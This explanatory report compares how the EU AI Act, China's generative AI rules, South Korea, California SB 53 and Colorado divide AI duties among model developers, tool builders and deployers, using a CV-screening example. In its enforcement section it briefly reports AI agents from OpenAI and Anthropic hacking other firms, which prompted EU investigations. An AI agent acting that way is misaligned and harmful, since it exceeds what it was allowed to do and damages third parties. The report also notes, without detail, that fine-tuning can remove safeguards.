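# How jurisdictions divide AI obligations between developers, service providers and deployers

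## Who takes part in making and using an AI system, and what can the law ask of each?

An artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain is the set of organisations that help build an AI system and put it to use. One company makes chips, another rents out data centres full of them, another trains a model, and others turn that model into products that banks, hospitals and employers buy. AI laws impose duties on only some of these organisations, and they differ in which ones. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on organisations along much of the chain. A 2025 California law covers only the companies that train the largest models. From January 2027, Colorado will regulate both the makers and the users of software that influences decisions about jobs, loans and homes. China and South Korea have their own definitions of the roles.

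The term "supply chain" simplifies how these actors are connected. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, described many separate actors linked by flows of data. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to count them. Starting from 36 model developers, they collected more than 13,000 public documents about them and identified about 9,700 connected organisations. They concluded that the structure is better understood as a network than as a line, because a company can both supply another firm and depend on it, and because user data often flows back to improve the original model. Their map is most detailed around the big developers and leaves out private deals, so it probably undercounts the smaller firms that build on models or merely use them.

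### The parties, and what each knows and can change

In a hiring example, developer A trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its day. Firm B builds a tool on that model that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Employer C uses the tool to fill a vacancy. D applies, the tool ranks D low, and C rejects D.

A may well rent computing capacity from a cloud host, first to train the model and later to run it. The host can see how much capacity a customer uses and can cut the customer off. It does not choose A's training data and would not normally know that CVs were involved.

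Developers have far more influence over the model itself than service providers or deployers do. They control the architecture, the training data and the built-in safeguards, as Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, and they know how much computing the training took. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but do not know how other people will use them. Some faults are hard to repair outside the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues, for instance, that if a model tends to reproduce sensitive training data, fixing the model is more reliable than putting overlapping safeguards in every product built on it.

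B decides what the product is for. It writes the instructions that the model follows, picks the ranking criteria, and may train the model further on past hiring data (fine-tuning). B can test the tool on real CVs, which A has little reason to do. But B cannot rebuild A's model, and it depends on A for information about how the model was developed. Reed and colleagues note that firms in B's position are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, although they customise the system for the setting where harm occurs.

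Other firms may stand between these parties. A distributor resells B's tool unchanged. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a website where developers upload models for others to download or run. If A uploads its model's weights (the numbers that fix a trained model's behaviour) to a hub, B can download a copy without A knowing. A then can't warn B or stop B from using the model. Teichmann explains that the AI Act treats openly released models more lightly because their developers have given up direct control over what happens downstream.

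C knows the vacancy, sees the applicants and decides how much the ranking counts. It can have a recruiter read every CV or only the top twenty, and it can stop using the tool at any time. But C often doesn't know about the weaknesses that A or B found earlier. D knows their own record best and might be the only person able to spot that the tool misread it, but D had no part in the process and may not know that software was involved.

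So no single organisation sees the whole system. Reed and colleagues explain that a risk can stay hidden from the organisation that finally uses a system because suppliers may withhold information for commercial reasons or not realise they have created a risk, or because the risk arises only when separately made parts work together. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a hiring chain in which a tool that recognises printed text feeds a text extractor, which feeds a predictor of candidate quality, which feeds the hiring product. A flaw in an early component can affect all the later ones. If A updates its model and the new version treats gaps in employment more harshly, the change could go unnoticed because A never tested for it, B tested the old version, and C sees only a list of names.

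There is no settled list of roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) counts six, from infrastructure to consumers. Teichmann works with four, separating fine-tuners from firms that embed a model in a product, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds three in the AI Act. One company can fill several roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. If A built its own screening tool and used it on its own applicants, A, B and C would be a single company. In the EU, that company could owe the duties of more than one role. In Colorado, it would be a deployer but probably not a developer, because the state's definition of "developer" excludes a firm that builds such a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for these decisions.

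### Duty-holder, trigger and content

A law that regulates this chain must specify who owes a duty (the duty-holder), what event makes the duty apply (the trigger) and what the duty-holder must then do (the content). Two laws may match on one of these and differ on the others.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, for example, places duties on developers and deployers of technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as a decision on a job, a loan or a home. B, as a developer, has duties when it creates a tool intended or marketed for such decisions, or when it learns that customers are using its tool for them in a way consistent with its intended and contracted uses. B must then give C documents describing the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data so far as B knows them, the tool's known limitations, and how to monitor it. C, as a deployer,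 has duties because it uses the tool, and must notify applicants that it does so. If C rejects D, it must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. D can then ask for a human to review the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

In Colorado, the maker of a component, such as A, counts as a developer and has obligations if it designed or marketed the component for use in this kind of system, but not if someone built the component in without the maker's actual knowledge.

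Other laws use different triggers. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of what anyone later does with it. Under the AI Act, the trigger is when a firm first supplies a model or system in the EU ("placing on the market") or supplies it for first use ("putting into service"). China's main rules on generative AI apply when a firm offers a service to the public. If A has finished training its model but released nothing, it therefore already has a legal role in California but may have none in China.

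Small differences in what triggers a duty can matter as much as who holds it. South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists employment assessments among the high-impact areas. But according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the Korean science ministry's guideline narrows this to fully automated hiring. If a recruiter at C reads B's ranking and then makes the decision, the high-impact duties probably don't apply in Korea, whereas in Colorado a ranking that affects the outcome is enough to trigger duties. B's obligations in Korea could therefore depend on how C organises its hiring, which B does not control.

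The content of duties varies just as widely. Some laws require a firm to test a system or manage its risks. Others require it to write and keep documents, notify the people affected, or report to an authority. South Korea requires operators of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science minister. California's SB 53 imposes lighter duties. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as focused on transparency and much narrower than an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

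Teichmann proposes four tests for how a legislator should match duties to parties: how much control a party has over the system, what harm it can foresee, how much it benefits and what it is capable of doing. In the hiring chain, no one company comes first on all four tests. A probably has the most expertise and money, B can best foresee what will go wrong in screening CVs, and C controls the decision. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every duty on one party would make it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would hold the organisation that uses the system mainly responsible, while recognising what its suppliers contributed to the risk. That seems right, but dividing duties has a drawback, since D has to work out which company to complain to.

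Dividing duties also makes each party depend on information from its supplier. The AI Act requires A to give B the information B needs to comply, and Colorado requires B to do something similar for C. C must then give D details about the tool and the data behind it, but only as far as the information from B extends, so D is unlikely to learn anything B didn't know.

### Duties in advance and liability after harm

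All the duties so far apply whether or not anyone comes to harm. C would break Colorado's law by failing to post its notice even if D got the job. Liability rules, by contrast, apply once harm has occurred and determine who must pay for it.

Colorado's statute contains both but keeps them separate. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation, notice and review duties, and must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. D cannot sue over a missing document but can sue for unlawful discrimination under the state's existing laws. A court would then decide how much of the fault is B's and how much is C's. B is liable only to the extent that C used the tool as B intended or contracted for. Completing the required paperwork is not a defence for either of them.

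In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties before harm occurs, while a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation afterward. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective software and components. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This fits a patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software more easily than a rejected job applicant, who would more naturally turn to discrimination law.

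Rules set in advance and liability rules cannot replace each other. Rules set in advance depend on legislators correctly guessing what could go wrong. Liability can cover harms that nobody listed, but the claimant needs evidence, and in the hiring chain A, B and C hold nearly all of it. Where liability depends on fault, Reed and colleagues stress that responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen it and taken precautions, which is harder to show when the system chooses its own steps.

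### The same words for different parties

The meanings of "deployer" and "developer" vary between sources. In the AI Act, the "deployer" is C, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Reed and colleagues call C the "user" and keep "deployer" for firms like B, remarking that the Act's vocabulary is unhelpful. In California, "developer" means a company that trains a very large model. In Colorado, it includes anyone who sells or leases a covered tool, so a shop that only resold B's product would be a developer there, though the EU would call it a distributor.

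South Korea's categories cause the most confusion. Its Act divides "AI business operators" into firms that develop and provide AI and firms that offer products or services using it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, written before the ministry issued its guidelines, took this to be in effect a distinction between developers and deployers, and an English summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, translates the second type as "AI deployer". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that neither type corresponds to the EU's terms. Park reports that the ministry regards an employer like C as a "user", whom operators must protect, rather than as an operator. Park criticises this reading and thinks a court could read the Act differently, as the guidelines do not bind judges.

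China's binding rules have no separate name for a company that only trains a model. They define a service provider as a party that uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface, which lets one firm's software use another's model. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law proposed by the scholars Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), would distinguish developers, providers and users, but Park considers its adoption unlikely.

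| Party in the hiring example | EU (AI Act) | China (generative AI rules) | South Korea (ministry's reading) | California (SB 53) | Colorado (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Service provider, if it offers a service to the public | AI development business operator | Frontier developer | Developer, if it designed or marketed the model for such decisions |
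| B, builds the CV tool | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Service provider, if it offers a service to the public | AI utilisation business operator, and usually a development operator too | None | Developer |
| C, uses the tool | Deployer | User | User | None | Deployer |
| D, the rejected applicant | Affected person | None | Affected person | None | Consumer |

"None" means only that the law in question gives the party no role. C, for example, still has to obey California's employment law, whichever software it buys.

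## How does the European Union divide duties between providers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act gives its longest list of duties to providers of AI systems, a shorter list to deployers, and a separate list to providers of general-purpose models. A deployer can become a provider by changing an AI system it bought.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This includes providers that supply the product for free and those based outside the EU. A firm that pays a contractor to write a CV-ranking tool and then sells it under its own brand is the provider.

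A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which doesn't require technical control. Employer C in the hiring example is therefore a deployer even if firm B runs the tool on its own servers. C's recruiters are not separate deployers, because they act on C's instructions.

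The Commission also says that a company is not a deployer if it orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, if an employer hands its whole search to a recruitment agency, the deployer duties might fall on the agency rather than the employer.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 16 sets out what the provider of such a system must do, and most of the work comes before the first sale. The full text, which a law firm has reprinted with this year's changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to:

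- run a risk-management process throughout the system's life;
- train and test the system on relevant and sufficiently representative data;
- write technical documentation, and instructions that explain the system's limits to deployers;
- build in automatic logs and ways for people to oversee the system;
- make the system adequately accurate, robust and secure;
- run a quality-management system, check that the product conforms to the Act, sign a declaration to that effect, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

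The provider of a hiring tool does the conformity check itself, without an outside inspector. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs, correct or withdraw the system if it doesn't comply with the rules, and report serious incidents.

Deployers' duties under Article 26 concern how they use the system. C must follow B's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. To the extent that C controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the tool appears to present a serious risk, C must stop using it and alert B and the authorities. C must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on existing staff, an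 employer must inform them and their representatives.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. A city council that screened CVs with B's tool would need to do this assessment before first use, but a private retailer using the same tool would not, even though the risk to applicants is the same.

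The European Union largely divides duties according to what each party can do. The deployer relies on the provider for controls as well as information, because the deployer's overseers can only use the controls that the provider built.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Developer A, which trained the model that B's tool uses, has duties under Article 53 as the provider of a general-purpose model. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), give firms like B the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If A releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights and architecture public, the first two duties do not apply unless the model poses systemic risk.

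The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties apply regardless of what B builds, and C owes none of them.

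*The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised model that finds security holes in critical software could therefore fall outside them, however dangerous it was.

### When a deployer or distributor becomes a provider

Article 25(1) transfers the provider's role to another party in certain cases. It applies to distributors, importers, deployers and anyone else. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, leads to three questions:

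1. Is the system already high-risk, and has the party put its own name or trademark on it? If so, that party becomes the provider, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently. A reseller that markets B's CV tool as its own would qualify.
2. Is the system already high-risk, and has the party substantially modified it so that it stays high-risk? A substantial modification is one that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If C retrained B's tool on its own hiring records in a way B never foresaw, C could become the provider.
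3. Was the system not high-risk, and has the party changed its intended purpose so that it now is? A firm that turned a general office chatbot into a CV screener would be the provider of a high-risk system.

A party that answers yes to any of these takes on all the duties in Article 16. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider. In July 2026, lawmakers specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. They also set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to provide it.

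The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That seems likely to become a standard clause in chatbot contracts, and it would leave the new provider without documents when it needs them. Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, though its closing words suggest that lawmakers meant to cancel only the duty to help.

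Slaughter and May list as an open question how much a deployer has to do to change a system's purpose. If a recruiter at C pastes forty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, for example, it is unclear whether C has changed the chatbot's purpose or merely used it. Slaughter and May also see "a degree of legal fiction" in the whole arrangement, since many provider duties presuppose knowledge or control that a deployer lacks. This objection is strongest in the chatbot case, because C could not document how A chose its training data, and if the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses, nobody has to tell C. But without Article 25(1), a firm could build a hiring system out of general-purpose parts and no one would be responsible for testing it.

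### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Article 25 covers AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission gave its view in guidelines published in July 2025, which are not binding but guide enforcement, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other.

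Suppose A's model has 500 billion weights and A trained it on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations

One third of that is 10^25. B now fine-tunes the model on two million old job applications of about 1,000 tokens each, or 2 × 10^9 tokens in all:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^21 operations

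B has used 0.02% of the original compute and would need about 1,700 times as much to reach the threshold. Its compute is also less than 1/500 of the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24. B therefore does not become a model provider, although it remains the provider of its high-risk CV tool. If it adjusted all the weights, B would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, which is closer to building a new model than to adapting one. A firm that crosses the threshold takes on a model provider's duties only for its modification, for example by adding to A's documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, the firm takes on the fuller set of duties.

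The test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from paperwork about models they barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while staying far below the one-third compute threshold. Slaughter and May report that the Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

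### What changed in July 2026

Few of the high-risk duties described so far are in force. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties a few days before the deadline.

| Duties | Who owes them | Apply from |
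|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Model providers | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; for marking the output of older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
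| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

Article 25 was postponed along with the rest of the high-risk chapter, so rebranding a CV-screening tool will not make anyone its provider until December 2027.

The regulation also softened the duty of AI literacy, one of the few that providers and deployers share. From February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Cooley describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and member states, which must support companies' efforts. But the amended Article 4 still applies to providers and deployers, so a company that did nothing would be in breach.

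### A ban that treats providers and deployers differently

The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and distinguishes between providers and deployers more sharply than the high-risk rules do.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatably produce the material without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that and to correct misuse. The European Parliament and Council mention filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, screening outputs and acting on reports of abuse. The provider of a general image generator must therefore plan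 for customers who will try to misuse it. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must respond as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, since a provider that published its weights can do less than one that offers the system through a website.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that creates ordinary pictures with an image generator that has weak safeguards does not break it, even if the generator produces an illegal image by accident. If one of the agency's designers gets around good safeguards to make a fake nude of a celebrity for a campaign, the agency is liable, but the provider may not be.

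This split seems sensible, because only the provider can fix the generator and only the user knows what the picture is for. But it relies heavily on the provider. People who use these systems for purely personal reasons are not deployers, so the ban on use does not cover someone at home who makes fake nudes of a classmate. Criminal law may still apply to them, but the only protection under the AI Act is the provider's safeguards.

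Deployers have more duties under the high-risk rules. C will have to supervise the CV tool and watch for problems, because a hiring tool can harm people even when everyone involved means well.

### Who has to disclose that AI is involved

Article 50 contains four transparency duties, and the Commission's July 2026 guidelines assign two to each role. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if someone has properly reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

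The provider is responsible for measures it can build into the product, and the deployer for those that depend on how the output is used. The maker of an image generator can't know whether a customer will use a picture of a politician as a private joke or in a news report. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools. A company that builds its own generator and publishes deepfakes with it must add both the hidden mark and the label.

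Article 50 applies to systems, so a firm that only supplies a model has no duty to mark anything. Slaughter and May call this "an odd quirk", because statistical text watermarking works by influencing which words the model generates. System providers are asking their model suppliers for help, and the Commission encourages suppliers to give it. Anthropic, which provides both models and systems, has added text watermarking to its models worldwide.

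The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. The Commission approved the content on 20 July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delayed formal adoption until translations were ready. Versions in the other EU languages were online by early November.

### Missing guidance and early enforcement

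In December 2025 the European Commission promised a long list of further guidelines for 2026. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, substantial modification, and the obligations of providers and deployers, among others. These would answer many of the questions about Article 25, but the value-chain guidelines do not appear to have been published. By September 2026 the Commission had published a draft on which systems count as high-risk, but Slaughter and May found that the standards and guidance on how to comply were "still nowhere to be seen". The new deadline is fixed and will apply even if the guidance is not ready.

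Enforcement has so far focused on model providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the Commission gained these powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

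The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that providers needed to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. A month later, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. By early December, the AI Office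 had apparently announced no fines or formal findings.

A party's role also affects which authority supervises it. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, such as systems for financial institutions and courts. National authorities supervise most other providers and nearly all deployers.

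### The hiring example under EU law

Suppose B starts selling its CV tool in January 2028. A must already give B information about the model under Article 53, and the two must also agree in writing what further help A will give. B is the provider of a high-risk system. It can't rely on the exemption for tools that perform only a minor task, because its tool profiles people. Before the first sale, B must test and document the tool, check that it meets the Act's requirements and register it. C must train and supervise the recruiters who use the tool and tell D that it is being used. After being rejected, D can ask C to explain the tool's role in the decision.

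If B instead starts selling the tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Until such a change, B could keep selling the same version to new employers, and neither B nor its customers would owe the high-risk duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. B therefore has a reason to launch early and put off major improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect D, but D might never learn that software had ranked the applicants.

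Suppose that B's tool is subject to the rules and C retrains it to give higher rankings to people who resemble C's best current staff. If B's conformity assessment did not allow for this change and the change affects compliance, C becomes the provider of the altered tool. It must carry out a new conformity assessment, with B's help, before putting the tool back into use. C is also still the deployer, so it must both write the instructions and follow them. The national authority supervises C in both roles, while A continues to answer to the AI Office for the model.

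## What does China require of firms that offer AI services to the public?

China places most of its AI duties on the firm that offers a service, whether or not that firm trained the model behind it. The country has no general AI law, but regulators have issued narrower rules, each for one kind of technology or service, and a firm can be subject to several at once. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on the main ones.

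### The rules before generative AI

The algorithm recommendation rules took effect in March 2022. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), they cover online services that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or generate information for users, or to dispatch work. The rules bind the service provider. A news app that licenses its ranking software from another company must still review the algorithm regularly, tell users roughly how it works, and let them turn personalised recommendations off. The company that wrote the software has no duties under the rules unless it also offers a service.

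China's deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for generating or editing text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, so it covers chatbots as well as deepfakes. The rules cover the supplier behind a service as well as its provider and users. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a service provider as whoever offers the service, a "technical supporter" as whoever gives the provider technical support, and a user as anyone who uses the service to make, copy, publish or transmit information. A user can therefore be someone making videos at home for fun, whereas the EU's definition of "deployer" excludes personal use.

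| Duty under the deep synthesis rules | Service provider | Technical supporter | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training data secure and protect personal information in it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review the algorithm, and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices | Yes | Yes | No |
| File the algorithm, if the service could influence public opinion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verify users' identities and screen what goes in and comes out | Yes | No | No |
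| Label the output | Yes | No | No |
| Make no illegal content and remove no labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition of a technical supporter is vague. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) clarifies it using the CAC's first list of filed algorithms, from June 2023. The technical supporters on that list were mainly firms that supply generative algorithms to business customers through a programming interface, and they had filed only eight of the 41 algorithms. Baidu filed a language model as a service provider and iFlytek filed one as a technical supporter, so a developer's role depended on how it sold its model.

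### Who counts as serving the public

China's main rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies them to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered it to the public there. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model and use it internally for years without becoming a provider under the Measures.

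A firm might still have other duties. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that trial measures issued in spring 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work.

Under Article 22 of the Interim Measures, a firm that supplies generative AI through a programming interface is also a provider. If developer A lets firm B build an app on its model through such an interface, A is a provider, and so is B when it offers the app. The Measures do not use the deep synthesis rules' term "technical supporter", so two firms that had different roles under those rules have the same role and duties under the Measures.

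The clause on interfaces is hard to reconcile with the public-service test. Suppose A supplies its model through an interface to only five banks, which use it for internal paperwork, so no member of the public uses it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* warns that "the public" has a very wide interpretation, and the Measures define users to include organisations as well as individuals. A would be unwise to assume that selling only to businesses keeps it outside the rules.

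Regulators added the public-service test after public consultation. The draft that the CAC released in April 2023 was not limited to public-facing services, according to Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. It would also have given providers three months to fine-tune their models after discovering unlawful content. Regulators cut back the duties in the final text, issued in July, which still mentions further training as a way to correct a model but sets no deadline. The change in scope matters more for the division of duties, because it removed firms that use generative AI only in-house from the rules.

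### What the provider owes

Under the Interim Measures, a provider must:

- use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information;
- work to improve the quality and diversity of training data, and set clear rules for the people who label it;
- take effective measures against discrimination when designing algorithms, choosing data, training the model and running the service;
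- bear responsibility as the producer of the content, and as the handler of any personal information involved;
- sign a service agreement with registered users;
- label generated content such as images and video;
- stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities;
- carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

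Several of these duties concern work that a developer finishes before it has any customers. A company that trains a model during 2026 and opens it to the public in March 2027 becomes a provider in March. Regulators can then ask where the training data came from and how the company's staff labelled it. If the company gathered the data unlawfully, changing the app will not fix the problem. A developer that hopes to launch in China therefore has to follow the training rules while it trains the model, even though the Measures would never apply to an identical model that was not offered to the public.

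If B only calls A's model and trains nothing, most of the training duties require little of it beyond checking that the model has a lawful source. But B is still responsible for what its app produces, including banned political content and "fake and harmful information". The AI Act has no general equivalent of this duty. B can filter outputs or suspend a user, but only A can retrain the model. Unlike Article 53 of the AI Act, the Measures don't require A to give B documentation, so B has to obtain that help by contract.

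Since September 2025, separate labelling measures have required providers to mark AI-generated content with visible labels, hidden labels in the file's metadata, or both, depending on the context. The service provider is responsible for both kinds, whereas the EU splits this responsibility between provider and deployer. App stores and content platforms must carry out their own checks.

The penalties are mostly small. The 2022 rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000). The Interim Measures largely refer to penalties in other laws, but they also let regulators suspend a service, which would hurt a large firm far more than those fines.

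### Filing a model service and registering an application

The duty to file depends on whether a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Latham & Watkins could find only one official guide to that phrase, a 2018 regulation that applies to forums, chat rooms, short videos and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act. The firm thought this description could cover almost every online information service.

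They also pointed out that the Interim Measures left it unclear whether B must file when A has already filed the model. The CAC now has a separate procedure for this. A service files with the national CAC, while an application that directly calls a filed model, through an interface or otherwise, only needs to register with the CAC's local office. A public chatbot that runs on A's own model would need to file, and a travel app that sends its questions to A's model would only need to register. The word "directly" suggests that B might have to file if it substantially retrained A's model, but the CAC's public notices do not set a threshold like the EU's one-third test.

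Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a provider must file within ten working days of launching, and the authorities must accept the filing if the papers are complete. DLA Piper says that filing for generative AI may also require the provider to pass a security assessment by the authorities.

At the end of 2025, the register contained 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures are in the CAC's (国家网信办) notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

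| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, local offices registered 520 applications, while the national CAC completed 497 filings. In 2025, filings had far outnumbered registrations. More of the growth now seems to come from products built on models that have already been filed.

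The same notice requires an application that is already online to display the name and number of the filed or registered model service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A user of B's travel app can therefore find out that it uses A's model.

Many products may be missing from the register. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), reported that the first phase of a CAC enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July. That is over six times as many as were on the register at the end of October. The comparison is rough, because some of those products probably broke other rules.

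### The 2026 rules on AI companions

In April 2026, the CAC and four other authorities issued rules for "human-like interaction services", which took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer-service bots, work assistants or educational tools unless these provide such interaction. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably do not cover internal use either.

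The companion's provider again has nearly all the duties, in addition to those in the earlier rules. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or design the service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. If a user's life appears to be in danger, it must contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must assess the service's safety before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The training data rules apply where the provider itself trains a model. If a start-up builds a companion on A's model, the start-up must notice a user's distress, and A has no separate role in these rules.

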